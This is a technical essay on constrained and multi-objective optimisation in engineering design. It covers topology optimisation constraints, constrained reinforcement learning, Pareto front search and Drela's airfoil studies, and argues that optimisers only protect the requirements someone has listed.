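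Kumar and Fernández printed some of their designs. One needed no supports, but another needed columns to keep it from collapsing under its own weight, because the overhang rule doesn't account for weight. With 36 or 72 candidate printing directions, the optimiser selected 90 degrees and dropped a useful bar from the cantilever. With 180 directions, it selected 92 degrees, kept the bar and produced a stiffer part. Their method selects the direction in which the overhang rule is least restrictive, which may not be the one that gives the stiffest part. Imposing the rule for a single direction increased the computing time from 158 to 450 seconds, and checking 180 directions increased it to 618.

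Researchers disagree about how much such rules reduce performance. *Self-supporting Topology Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2017) reports printable parts whose compliance is very close to that of the unconstrained optimum. *Manufacturing Complex Structures Through Interfacial Self-Organization* (2026) claims that adapting topology optimisation to existing manufacturing methods can severely reduce its benefits. Neither paper is neutral, since the first promotes a constraint and the second promotes a new manufacturing process that would make such constraints unnecessary. The loss also depends on the part. A beam whose best layout already slopes at 45 degrees loses little, while one whose best layout includes a long horizontal bar needs a different layout or printing direction.

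### Stress limits

A stiff part can still crack at an inside corner where stress concentrates, so strength needs its own constraint. The natural one is to keep the von Mises stress, a single number that engineers compare with the strength of the material, below a limit everywhere, which means one constraint for each element. *Stress-constrained continuum topology optimization* (2016) identifies two main approaches: keep all the local limits but work only with those that are currently active, or combine them into one or a few. *Large scale three-dimensional manufacturing tolerant stress-constrained topology optimization* (2020) keeps them all, handling up to hundreds of millions of stress constraints with a refinement of the Lagrangian approach.

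Pedrini and colleagues combined the stress limits into a single value, which they repeatedly rescaled to match the true peak stress. They first optimised an L-shaped bracket for stiffness alone, then again with a stress limit of 70% of the first bracket's peak. The new peak was 0.700 times the old one on both meshes, so the constraint was active and the design had no margin below the limit. The new bracket had a rounded inside corner, and one of its arms had split into more members.

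This raised compliance by 3.6% on the fine mesh and 12.0% on the coarse mesh. The researchers then repeated the coarse run four times with small changes in the numerical method, such as a tighter tolerance, and the increase was between 24% and 26%. The stress ratio was 0.700 every time, and the designs without a stress limit agreed to within 0.01%. The stress-limited problem seems to have several locally best designs, and minor numerical details determine which one the optimiser reaches. An engineer who ran it once and got a 26% increase might consider that too large and relax the stress limit, although a design with a 12% increase existed on the same mesh.

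Arrieta and colleagues' results on a beam splitter, which divides light between two outputs, also suggest that much of the apparent loss in performance from a requirement may be due to a poor search. With a minimum size of 16 pixels, one way of averaging the densities gave an objective value no more than 1.25 times that of the unconstrained design. With two other ways, the ratios were 3.24 and about 40 when the runs reached their limit of 400 iterations.

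Pedrini and colleagues' stress formula leaves out elements close to the loads and supports, where idealised loading makes calculated stresses unreliable. On a real bracket these are the areas around the bolts, so somebody has to check them separately. A limit on stress under one steady load is also a poor guide to whether a part will survive being loaded and unloaded many thousands of times. In *Stress-constrained Topology Optimization for Metamaterial Microstructure Design*, Chen, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) add constraints against fatigue and compare the designs that different fatigue criteria produce. They assume cycles of constant size, whereas the load on many real parts varies from one cycle to the next.

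One constraint can create the need for another. *Multi-Constrained Topology Optimization via the Topological Sensitivity* (2022) minimises volume under a stress limit and adds a limit on compliance "to avoid pathological situations". A part can meet a stress limit and still be far too flexible.

A design that meets every constraint is still a grid of densities, which engineers must convert into smooth surfaces before a factory can use it. *Smooth geometry extraction from SIMP topology optimization* (2025) describes this conversion as an active research problem, because smoothing should remove the jagged edges without altering the features that make the design work. Smoothing moves the surface slightly, so it can push a part that is already at its stress limit past that limit.

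### Constraints that protect more than they name

Some constraints also improve properties that their formulas don't measure. According to *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (2020), Amir and Lazarov found that controlling the minimum size of members and gaps can produce parts that are strong enough without any stress constraint. A maximum member size can make a part more resistant to buckling and local damage, because it forces the optimiser to use several members instead of one thick one. The data-driven method that discards thin layouts imposes a minimum length to keep the simulation's mesh generator from failing, and its inventors describe easier manufacture as a beneficial side effect.

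Pedrini and colleagues provide figures for one such effect. Their 60% rule spread a cantilever's material into thin internal walls, much like the inside of a bone. Compared with a cantilever of the same volume designed without the rule, it had 15.8% more compliance under the load in the objective, but 7.8% less under a sideways load that the objective did not include. Earlier researchers had proposed the rule partly to make parts tolerate changes in load, so the improvement under the sideways load was not luck. Still, an engineer who uses the rule does not need to list every direction from which a load might come. The rule protects only against problems that spreading the material happens to help with. It is unlikely to make parts easier to inspect, since thin internal walls are hard to see.

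### When no design is left

Constraints can also remove every candidate. No bracket in the table both weighs less than 2.5 kg and bends at most 6.5 mm. A weighted sum of mass and deflection would still return A or C, without revealing the conflict. A constrained search returns no acceptable design, so the engineer knows that she must relax a limit or find new candidates, but not which limit the users would rather give up.

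In a large numerical problem, infeasibility is harder to recognise, because an optimiser may fail to converge on a problem that is impossible or merely hard. The beam problem in *EngiBench* (2025), a collection of engineering problems for research on automated design, includes an optional 45-degree overhang constraint. This constraint often caused convergence trouble when the volume limit allowed too little material, so the dataset leaves it out for now. That is reasonable for a research dataset, but anyone who trains a design program on those beams is again omitting a known requirement.

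Kumar and Fernández found a conflict with a clearer cause. If every cavity must be large and rounded, the surfaces at some inside corners cannot also be steep enough to print. For larger minimum sizes, they therefore apply the overhang rule only to the dilated version of the part, where the two requirements do not conflict. The intermediate version, the one to be manufactured, may then break the rule at those corners.

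### Limits on what an AI agent does

Reinforcement learning has a close parallel. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward to maximise and sets limits on other quantities:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k.

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), J_R is the expected total reward, J_k is the expected cost of kind k, and d_k is the limit on that cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) develops a version for characters in video games. Each cost equals 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 when it does not, so each limit is the largest share of the time the agent may show that behaviour. A designer can limit the agent to standing in lava at most 1% of the time without deciding how bad lava is compared with reaching the goal late.

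The first experiments used fixed penalties to train an agent to reach a goal in a small arena, with seven penalty weights tested for each additional requirement. With one requirement, to look at a marker 90% of the time, many of the weights worked. When a lava limit was added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

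They then stated the limits directly and let the multipliers adjust during training, much as in the Lagrangian approach. The agent could satisfy each of five limits on its own and still reach the goal. With all five imposed together, it satisfied every limit but failed completely at the task, because it settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no limits and was hard to leave. The researchers solved this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all five limits and reached the goal. It learned faster when the multiplier on this new requirement could also raise the weight of the ordinary reward. The method also worked with four limits in a much larger game world, although training took up to 50 million steps.

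Another test required that the agent never touch the ground. No behaviour could satisfy this limit, so its multiplier kept growing and learning eventually collapsed. Scaling the multipliers so that their sum could not exceed a fixed value prevented the collapse, but a designer who relies on this scaling still needs to check for limits that the agent never meets.

The comparison with fixed penalties is not entirely even. Each penalty run lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five limits lasted 10 million, and Roy and colleagues accept that an expert or a smarter search could find weights in fewer trials. Still, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations in such a grid by seven, whereas a new limit adds only one number, which the designer can usually choose from the meaning of the requirement. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites later work that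 applies constrained training to language models and to models that control robots.

These limits apply to averages, so they leave a gap much like the one in the overhang rule. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava can avoid it in 99 episodes and stand in it throughout the hundredth. A designer who fears a single long exposure has to limit the longest exposure instead.

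## Searching the Pareto front when an objective is missing

With penalties and hard constraints, the engineer must choose a weight or a limit before the search starts. Often she cannot choose it sensibly until she knows what she would have to give up. Searching for the Pareto front postpones that choice. She states several objectives, the search returns the best trade-offs among them, and she picks one afterwards.

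One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates. Bracket B (2.60 kg, 6.0 mm) dominates E (2.65 kg, 6.1 mm) and D (2.70 kg, 6.2 mm) on mass and deflection. Among A, B and C, each heavier bracket bends less, so none dominates another and the three make up the front.

### Tracing the front by tightening a limit

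The ε-constraint method, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits to Haimes and colleagues in 1971, minimises one objective and turns the others into limits. With mass and deflection it works as follows:

1. Minimise mass with no limit on deflection.
2. Among the designs that share this lowest mass, find the one that bends least. Without this step the method could return a design that ties on mass but bends more than it needs to.
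3. Record the design and set the deflection limit just below its deflection.
4. Minimise mass under the new limit and go back to step 2. Stop when no design meets the limit.

For the five brackets, the first round gives A. The second round allows only deflections below 9.0 mm and gives B, and the third allows only those below 6.0 mm and gives C. No bracket bends less than 3.0 mm, so the method stops with the complete front. The method works whether the front bulges towards the low corner or away from it, so it finds B, which no weighted sum of mass and deflection can reach.

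*Branch-and-bound for bi-objective integer programming* (2018) notes that if the second objective takes only whole-number values, lowering the limit by 1 each time is enough to find every point on the front. When dimensions vary continuously, the front usually has infinitely many points, so the engineer samples it with a grid of limits.

*A multi-objective mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) applies the method to 3D printing. Its two objectives are the total hours by which parts finish before or after their due dates and the build-plate area left empty. For eight parts and two printers, the method found the whole front, seven plans, in 71 seconds. A plan with three print jobs misses the due dates by a total of 11.72 hours and leaves 92,050 mm² empty. A plan with two jobs misses them by 15.38 hours and leaves 42,050 mm² empty. The other five plans use a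 single job and range from 54.81 hours with 296 mm² empty to 130.41 hours with 2 mm² empty, so filling another 294 mm² adds about 76 hours.

No planner would want that last saving, but few could have said in advance how many hours a square millimetre was worth. A Pareto front search solves this problem. The bracket engineer can likewise see that B weighs 600 g more than A and bends 3 mm less, and that C weighs 400 g more than B and bends another 3 mm less. She can choose B without having set a weighting or a limit beforehand.

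The method takes much more computation as objectives are added, because each objective except the first needs its own series of limits. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), which concerns automatic control, runs one optimisation for every combination of limits on a grid. Five objectives, with ten limits for each of four, would require 10,000 optimisations.

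### Evolving a whole front at once

Evolutionary methods keep many candidate designs at the same time and improve them together. The best-known is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, describe its steps:

1. Create a random population of N designs.
2. Produce N new designs by combining pairs of existing ones and making small random changes.
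3. Pool all 2N designs and sort them by dominance. The first layer contains the designs that nothing in the pool dominates, the second contains those that nothing dominates once the first layer is gone, and so on.
4. Fill the next population layer by layer until a layer no longer fits.
5. From that layer, keep the designs with the largest crowding distance, then return to step 2.

The crowding distance measures how isolated a design is, so that the survivors spread along the front. To compute it, the algorithm sorts the layer on each objective. The best and worst designs on that objective get an infinite score, which protects the ends of the front. Every other design gets the gap between its two neighbours divided by the full range. A design's crowding distance is the sum of its scores over all the objectives.

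In a pool of the five brackets, the first layer is A, B and C. E forms the second layer and D the third, because E is slightly lighter and stiffer than D. If the next population had room for four brackets, the algorithm would discard only D, the one bracket the users could accept.

Neither NSGA-II nor the complete ε-constraint method is better on every problem. On five printing problems with eight parts each, the true front had 5.0 points on average. The ε-constraint method found all of them, while a single run of NSGA-II found 3.1 on average. The points NSGA-II missed mattered little, since its fronts still covered 99.2% of the hypervolume, the area of the trade-off plot that a front dominates. With 40 parts, none of the ε-constraint method's optimisations finished within the 60-second limit, and its fronts covered 52% of the hypervolume of the best known front, compared with 98% for NSGA-II.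 An engineer with a large problem therefore usually has an approximate front, which may lack some good designs even when her list of objectives is complete.

### Brill's argument

By the late 1970s, planners were turning to multi-objective models because a single measure such as cost left out much of what they cared about. Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that the builders of these models, like those of the older ones, were optimistic in expecting to obtain "the answer". He gave two reasons to doubt that they would. People's preferences can be "wavy", so that several separate plans each look better than their neighbours. And if the analysis omits an element of the plan, the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the dominated plans, instead of on the Pareto front.

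The second reason is more damaging, because the purpose of a front search is to discard dominated designs. This reason depends on two facts about adding a new objective, g. Suppose that lower is better on every objective.

Adding g never removes a design from the front unless another design ties with it on every original objective. Suppose a design x is on the original front and a design y dominates it once g counts. Then y is at least as good as x on every original objective. If y were better on any of them, it would already have dominated x, and x would not have been on the front. So y must tie with x on all of them. Such ties matter in practice. For example, a bracket with the same mass and deflection as B but an inspection time of 3 hours would share B's place on the original front, then remove B from the front once inspection time counted.

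Adding the missing objective g can also bring a previously dominated design x onto the Pareto front. Ties aside, this happens exactly when x has a lower g than every design that dominates it on the original objectives. Any design that dominates x once g is included must be at least as good on the original objectives, so it already dominated x before. A design that dominated x before still does unless it is worse than x on g.

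Bracket D meets this condition because it takes 1 hour to inspect, while B and E, which dominate it on mass and deflection, take 5 hours and 1.5 hours. E also meets it, because only B dominates it and B takes longer to inspect. Adding inspection time as an objective therefore brings D and E onto the front with A, B and C, so all five brackets are on it.

So the engineer cannot repair the omission by examining the front she already has. Suppose she computes the front on mass and deflection, then remembers inspection time and calculates it for the three brackets on the front. She gets 6, 5 and 7 hours, and may conclude that an inspection under 5 hours is impossible. To find D she would have to run the search again with the third objective, or go back to the discarded designs if she had saved them. D is only 100 g heavier than B and bends only 0.2 mm more, and Brill's later method for generating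 alternatives makes use of small differences like these.

Brill claimed only that the best design may be among the dominated ones. Omitting an objective does no harm if it always improves when the stated ones do. For example, if a bracket's cost depends only on its mass and rises with it, a bracket that is dominated on mass and deflection can't be cheaper than the one that dominates it. Omitting a property such as inspection time can make the search miss the best design, because inspection time can vary while mass and deflection stay almost the same.

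Castability still has to be a hard constraint, because design E is on the front for mass, deflection and inspection time but the foundry cannot cast it. The constraint removes E and can also bring other designs onto the front, if only uncastable designs dominated them.

### How fast the front grows

Since adding an objective can recover good designs, the engineer might list every objective she can think of. By the first fact, this removes no designs already on the front. But the front grows as she adds objectives, so it rules out fewer and fewer designs.

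A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are n designs and m objectives, with no ties, and that a design's rank on one objective gives no clue to its rank on another. Write μ(n, m) for the expected number of designs on the front. With one objective there is a single best design, so μ(n, 1) = 1. With more, sort the designs from best to worst on the last objective. Only the k − 1 designs ahead of the k-th one can dominate it. It is therefore on the front if it belongs to the front of the first k designs on the other m − 1 objectives. Since each of those k designs is equally likely to belong to that front, the probability is μ(k, m − 1)/k. Adding these probabilities gives

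μ(n, m) = Σ μ(k, m − 1)/k, for k = 1 to n.

Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2004), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, use the same recurrence to predict how many database records will survive a search of this kind. With two objectives it reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 designs. Working through the recurrence for larger m gives these values:

| Number of objectives | Expected front, out of 1,000 designs |
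|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) show that as the number of designs n grows, almost every design is on the front once the number of objectives m exceeds about 2·log₂ n. For 1,000 designs, that is about 20 objectives, at which roughly one dominated design is expected. They also cite a well-known approximation for the size of the front with a fixed number of objectives, (log n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, but it holds only for very large n. For 1,000 designs and ten objectives it gives 99, far below the 765 in the table.

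The table also gives a rough measure of Brill's argument. With three objectives, the front has 29 designs on average, and a search on only two of the objectives finds 7.5 of them. If users were equally likely to prefer any design on the three-objective front, the two-objective search would miss their choice about three times in four. On the same assumption, a search on nine objectives out of ten would miss it about one time in seven. The risk is lower largely because the nine-objective search discards so little, leaving about 660 designs to choose from.

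Computed fronts grow with the number of objectives in much the same way as fronts of random points, although real designs are not random. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) worked out every solution to a set of artificial problems with ten yes-or-no variables. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. They explain the growth by the probability that one of two random designs dominates the other. With m independent objectives, this probability is 1/2^(m−1), which is one half for two objectives but only 1 in 512 for ten. With more than 13 objectives, two designs from the front differed from each other as much as two designs picked at random.

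Describing such a front takes a great many designs. *Dominance Move calculation using a MIP approach* (2020) gives a guideline of m·r^(m−1), where m is the number of objectives and r is the desired resolution. With r = 10, two objectives need 20 designs, five need 50,000 and ten need ten billion. The same paper notes that researchers often use far fewer, such as 126 designs for five objectives and 275 for ten. Plotting each pair of objectives separately also takes 45 plots for ten objectives, and none of them shows whether one design dominates another overall.

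### What goes wrong in the search itself

The algorithms also work less well when there are many objectives. Corne and Knowles (2009), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, point out that with five or more objectives most of the population is likely to be non-dominated, so sorting by dominance does little to distinguish one design from another. NSGA-II must then rely on crowding distance, and Zheng and Doerr show that this measure fails too.

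Their example has four objectives, with higher values better, and five designs, here labelled V to Z:

| Design | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| W | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| X | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| Y | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| Z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Z is a balanced compromise, far from the other four designs, which form two pairs of near-duplicates. A good measure of isolation would give Z a high score so that the algorithm kept it, but crowding distance gives it the lowest score of the five. On the first objective, the designs ranked on either side of Z score 99 and 101, a gap of only 2 in a range of 101, and the gap is the same on the other three objectives. Adding the four gaps as fractions of the range gives Z a crowding distance of 8/101, or about 0.08. Every other design scores at least 0.98, so if the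 algorithm had to drop one of the five, it would drop Z.

The fault arises because NSGA-II treats each objective separately, so a design's neighbours on one objective may be far away on the rest. With two objectives this cannot happen, because sorting a front from best to worst on one objective sorts it from worst to best on the other. Zheng and Doerr prove that on a simple test problem with three or more objectives, NSGA-II almost certainly misses a fixed share of the front for a time that grows exponentially with the front's size. This happens even though every solution to the problem is on the front and the population is several times larger than the number of points to find. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves a similar failure on another test problem with four or more objectives.

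These proofs concern artificial problems and require the algorithm to find every point on the front, which few engineers would demand. NSGA-II's successor, NSGA-III, replaces crowding distance with reference points spread across the objective space, and Zheng and Doerr cite a later analysis showing that it avoids the difficulties they proved. But a better algorithm still returns a very large front.

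### Shortening the front again

Goulart (2014), in *Preference-guided Evolutionary Algorithms for Optimization with Many Objectives*, argues that finding large fronts more efficiently is not enough, because a person still has the problem of choosing from a huge number of designs. He proposes that the person express preferences during the search, so that the algorithm explores only part of the front. In his tests, algorithms that used preferences did significantly better than those that did not.

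An engineer can express a preference as a reference point, which is a set of target values for the objectives. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki proposed such targets as an alternative to weights. Users usually find it easier to name a target than an exchange rate between objectives. The bracket engineer might ask for 2.5 kg, 6.5 mm and 2 hours, and rank each bracket by its worst shortfall as a percentage of the target. B misses the inspection target by 150%, and A and C miss it by even more. D meets two targets and misses the mass target by 8%, while E misses it by 6%. The targets reduce the front from five brackets to two serious candidates. But E ranks first, because none of the targets covers the foundry.

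Corne and Knowles compared several ways of ranking the designs within a front, on problems with 5 to 20 objectives. Simple variants of average ranking usually did best. Average ranking ranks the designs on each objective separately and then averages the ranks. It needs no targets or weights, but it counts every objective equally, which is a judgement about what matters. It puts B first, E second and D third on mass, deflection and inspection time.

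The front may also grow more slowly than the table suggests, because the table assumes independent objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues note that one design is more likely to dominate another when the objectives are positively correlated, and less likely when they conflict. A bracket's mass and the cost of its metal rise together, so adding cost to a list that contains mass enlarges the front very little. Mass and deflection conflict, so a front on those two is larger than the model predicts. Ten objectives that mostly measure the same three concerns may therefore produce a front closer in size to that for three objectives.

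This suggests dropping the redundant objectives, which Goulart lists among the standard remedies. If two objectives rank all the designs in the same order, removing either leaves the front unchanged. If their rankings only mostly agree, removing one can take designs off the front but, ties aside, cannot add any, which is Brill's argument in reverse. In the example of the five brackets, dropping mass from the three objectives loses only A, and dropping deflection loses only C, both of which the users would reject anyway. But dropping inspection time loses D and E. An engineer under pressure to shorten her list might well drop inspection time, since it is the hardest of the three to calculate.

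## The argument that every repair needs a complete list

An engineer who drops inspection time from her objectives loses bracket D, and she will get it back only if somebody remembers that inspections matter. She would face the same difficulty with a penalty or a hard constraint. The enumeration argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Penalties, constraints and Pareto objectives affect the search only through the quantities they name.
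2. An optimiser with spare degrees of freedom will change unnamed quantities whenever this improves a named one.
3. Some of the unnamed quantities are requirements.
4. Each repair therefore protects only the requirements that someone has listed, so the engineer can rely on the result only if her list is complete. But an incomplete list was the problem she started with.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it has exceptions. Impact penalties penalize change in general, and a rule that spreads material through a part can also help it resist loads that nobody listed. Brill's warning that the best plan may be a dominated one applies the complete-list argument to Pareto search.

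The second premise is an empirical claim, and its strength depends on how much freedom the optimiser has and how closely the named and unnamed quantities are linked. For example, a lighter bracket usually bends more but doesn't necessarily take longer to inspect. The argument therefore shows that an unlisted requirement is unprotected, but not that the design will violate it.

### Three rounds with the brackets

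As before, minimising mass returns A, and adding a deflection limit of 6.5 mm returns B, which takes 5 hours to inspect. The engineer then limits inspection to 2 hours, which leaves only D and E. The optimiser returns E because it is 50 g lighter, but the foundry cannot cast it. The optimiser returns D only after she adds castability as a constraint.

Castability did not matter in the first two rounds, because the foundry can cast both A and B. Adding the constraint then would have changed nothing, and the engineer might have thought it unnecessary. It began to matter when the inspection limit ruled out B. She therefore cannot complete her list by checking the current design for faults, because correcting one fault can lead the optimiser to a design with a different one.

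With five brackets this is only a nuisance. The engineer could have written no constraints, crossed out each bracket that somebody rejected and taken the next lightest. She would have gone from A to B to E to D in the same number of rounds. That doesn't work when dimensions vary continuously, because crossing out one shape leaves almost identical shapes beside it. She then has to write down what is wrong with the rejected shape, and the next one may have another fault that she hasn't written down yet.

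### An airfoil for a human-powered aircraft

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes such rounds on a real product, the DAE-11 airfoil, or wing cross-section. Drela had designed it by traditional methods in 1987 for the Daedalus human-powered aircraft, and he later tried to improve it by numerical optimisation. His objective was the drag coefficient, a scaled measure of drag, at a fixed lift coefficient, the matching measure of lift. The design variables were the sizes of sine waves added to the surface, so more variables allowed finer detail.

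In the first run he fixed only the lift and gave the optimiser 40 variables. The airfoil soon became very thin and physically impossible to make, as he had expected. After what he calls "a number of optimization attempts" he arrived at five further constraints:

- a thickness of 12.8% of the chord (the distance from front edge to back edge), measured a third of the way back;
- a thickness of 1.4% of the chord near the back edge;
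- a fixed angle at the back edge;
- a smooth nose, because the optimiser otherwise produced a sharp one like a chisel;
- a fixed pitching moment, the tendency of the air to twist the wing, because the optimiser strongly increased the nose-down twist and the wing would have needed a heavier structure.

Drela had to discover which properties to constrain, but he copied all five values from an existing airfoil, the DAE-11. An engineer designing a new kind of product would have to work out both the properties and their values.

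With these constraints, he minimised drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The printed drag coefficients fall from 0.0994 to 0.0836, which he describes as a 13% reduction. The graph's axis runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100, so the intended values are almost certainly 0.00994 and 0.00836. That would be a reduction of about 16%, so either the percentage or one of the coefficients must contain another error. The discrepancy does not affect his argument, because the reduction turned out to be of little use.

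When he calculated drag at other lift coefficients, he found the gain only in a narrow range around 1.25. This range shrank as he allowed more variables, until it had almost vanished. The cause was a small bump that the optimiser had added to the surface. At low speeds, air flowing smoothly over a wing can separate from the surface, become turbulent and reattach further back, enclosing a bubble of stagnant air. Mixing in this bubble adds drag. The bump reduced this drag by filling the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift the air separates off the bump and forms a bigger bubble, while at higher lift the air becomes turbulent too early, which adds friction and soon makes the wing stall.

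Drela then had the optimiser minimise a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and later at six.

| Sampled lift coefficients | Variables needed to approach the optimum | Bumps | Result compared with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | much worse away from 1.25 |
| 1.0, 1.5 | 60 | 2 | still worse in practice, but less severely |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 90 | 6 | probably slightly better at lower lift, if denser sampling removed the bumps |

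Each bump sat where the bubble forms at one of the sampled lift coefficients, and drag rose again between those coefficients. Drela writes that this solution "could not have been foreseen by even the most experienced aerodynamicist". The surface also became slightly irregular over most of its length, which had almost no effect on drag, so nothing in the formulation discouraged it.

The bumps are weaker evidence for the enumeration argument than they first appear. Drela knew that the aircraft would fly at lift coefficients between 1.0 and 1.5, so he had not overlooked the need for low drag over that range. His difficulty was representing a continuous range with a few sampled points.

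Other features of the six-condition airfoil fit the argument better. It had a strongly curved back edge, a hollow in the upper surface and changes of curvature underneath, which would be hard to build with the techniques used for human-powered aircraft. Sharpe and Hansman (2025) mention a likely reason in *NeuralFoil*, a paper on a fast program for analysing airfoils. Very light wings often have a covering that shrinks to fit, and it needs an airfoil that is convex everywhere. Drela had known these building techniques for years, but he saw no way to predict that the optimiser would produce these features. He would have had to add constraints and start again. He concluded that optimisation is "still an iterative cut-and-try undertaking", in which the engineer now revises the formulation instead of the shape.

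### A thickness limit that measured the wrong thing

Drela's other example is the RAE-2822, an airfoil for aircraft that fly close to the speed of sound. At such speeds, part of the air over the wing moves faster than sound and usually slows abruptly in a shock, which causes drag. He minimised drag at Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound, while holding fixed the lift, the angles at the front and back edges, and the thickness at 35% of the chord.

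The result had 40% less drag and exactly the required thickness at 35% of the chord, but it was too thin on either side of that point. An airliner's wing contains a wide structural box, and the airfoil has to be thick enough across the box's whole width. Drela had listed the right requirement, strength, but had used the thickness at a single point as a proxy for it.

He replaced the thickness limit with one on strain, which is how far the material stretches or shortens under load. For a given bending load, the strain at a point on the skin is

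ε = (y − y₀) / ∮(y − y₀)² t ds,

where y is the height of the point, y₀ is the height of the bending axis, t is the thickness of the skin, and the integral runs around the airfoil. He fixed the root-mean-square value of ε over the structural box. Thinning the box anywhere reduces the integral and raises the strain, so the optimiser could no longer satisfy the constraint by preserving one spot.

This version cut the drag coefficient from 0.0178 to 0.0112, or 37%, but the underside had a deep hollow in front of the box, which Drela thought might be impractical. The gain was again concentrated near the sampled speed, and drag increased considerably at lower speeds. Averaging over four Mach numbers from 0.68 to 0.76 gave an improvement he considered attractive, apart from the hollow, a rather thin back edge and a more strongly nose-down pitching moment. He had constrained pitching moment in the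 Daedalus problem but not here. An engineer who has learned a requirement from one product may still leave it off her list for the next.

### How many flight conditions are enough?

Drela expected the bumps to merge into a smooth surface if he sampled enough conditions. He proposed that the number of sampled conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design variables, because each extra variable lets the optimiser shape finer details. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) turned this into a theorem in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. With m free design variables and fixed weights, the designer needs at least m + 1 sampled conditions.

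Suppose she samples r conditions and minimises the weighted sum of their drags, with positive weights w₁ to w_r. For condition i, let gᵢ be the gradient of drag, which is the list of rates at which drag changes with each design variable. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At the optimum, w₁g₁ + … + w_r g_r = 0. Otherwise a small change to the design would reduce the weighted sum.
2. Any one of the gradients is therefore a combination of the others, so together they span at most r − 1 dimensions.
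3. If r is no larger than m, the space of designs has more dimensions than the gradients span. At least one direction, v, is perpendicular to all of them. Moving the design a small distance t along v changes the drag at each sampled condition only by an amount of order t².
4. Take an unsampled condition whose gradient is not perpendicular to v. Moving the right way along v reduces its drag by an amount of order t, which is much larger than t² when t is small.
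5. If the designer adds this condition to her list, the old design is no longer optimal, whatever positive weights she gives to the conditions.

In an invented example with one variable, x is the position of a bump and s the position of the bubble, both as fractions of the chord, and the extra drag is (x − s)². A designer who samples only s = 0.50 gets x = 0.50. Moving the bump to 0.51 would add 0.0001 to the extra drag at s = 0.50, but at the unsampled s = 0.60 it would cut the extra drag from 0.0100 to 0.0081, a reduction 19 times as large as the increase.

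Now suppose she samples two conditions, s = 0.40 and s = 0.60, with equal weights. This meets the m + 1 rule, and she can no longer improve one condition without hurting the other by about as much. But the optimum is again x = 0.50, so she gets the same airfoil as she did without following the rule.

The theorem is therefore only a local, first-order result. It shows that a slightly different design would do better somewhere with almost no loss of performance, but not how much better, and the improvement may end after a tiny change to the design. It doesn't show that the airfoil performs badly between the sampled conditions, or that m + 1 conditions are enough to make it perform well. A later paper on airfoil optimisation cites the theorem as a mathematical validation of Drela's hypothesis. That is fair for the number of conditions, but not for the severity of the harm he observed.

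The experiments in the same report support this reading. Li and colleagues minimised drag between Mach 0.7 and 0.8 with 20 variables and only four sampled conditions, far below the 21 that the theorem requires. The drag curve dipped at the four sampled speeds, but drag was at least 46% below that of the starting airfoil at all 24 speeds they checked, and 81% below it overall. The dips were absent at the 25th step and appeared only near the end of the run, at about the 32nd. The simulation ignored the air's viscosity, so it could not contain the separation bubbles that caused Drela's worst results, and the starting airfoil performed poorly at those speeds. The result therefore shows only that an airfoil can be over-fitted to a few conditions and still be a large improvement at the rest.

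### Taking freedom away from the optimiser

The enumeration argument assumes that the optimiser has spare freedom, so an engineer can respond by removing some. If plate thickness is the only design variable, the bolts stay where they are and a technician can reach them as easily as before, even though the engineer never listed access as a requirement. However, this also rules out any design that improves access by moving the bolts.

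Drela recommends cutting the number of variables to the absolute minimum, either directly or through constraints such as a limit on surface curvature. He admits that nobody knows the right number for a new problem and that too few variables may yield a much poorer design. According to Li and colleagues, if every available shape comes from a family that experts already understand, the optimiser only chooses among predetermined shapes, and the result is as useful as the family. The choice of variables therefore contains some of the experts' unwritten requirements.

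Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, took their variables from the patterns that account for most of the variation in shape among a library of existing airfoils. With twelve of these patterns, they reduced drag by 95% at one flight condition in a simulation without viscosity. The airfoil still performed poorly at other speeds and loads, as did one optimised for two conditions. Taking the variables from existing airfoils therefore did not prevent the optimised shapes from fitting the chosen conditions too closely.

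This happens because of the physics as much as the number of variables. At these speeds the optimiser reduces drag by removing the shock, and the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz proved that a shock-free airfoil develops a shock again if the speed changes slightly. An airfoil with a weak shock at its design speed often performs better at other speeds.

Poole and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Instead of minimising drag at a fixed speed, they maximised a measure of the aircraft's range,

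M·C_L / C_D,

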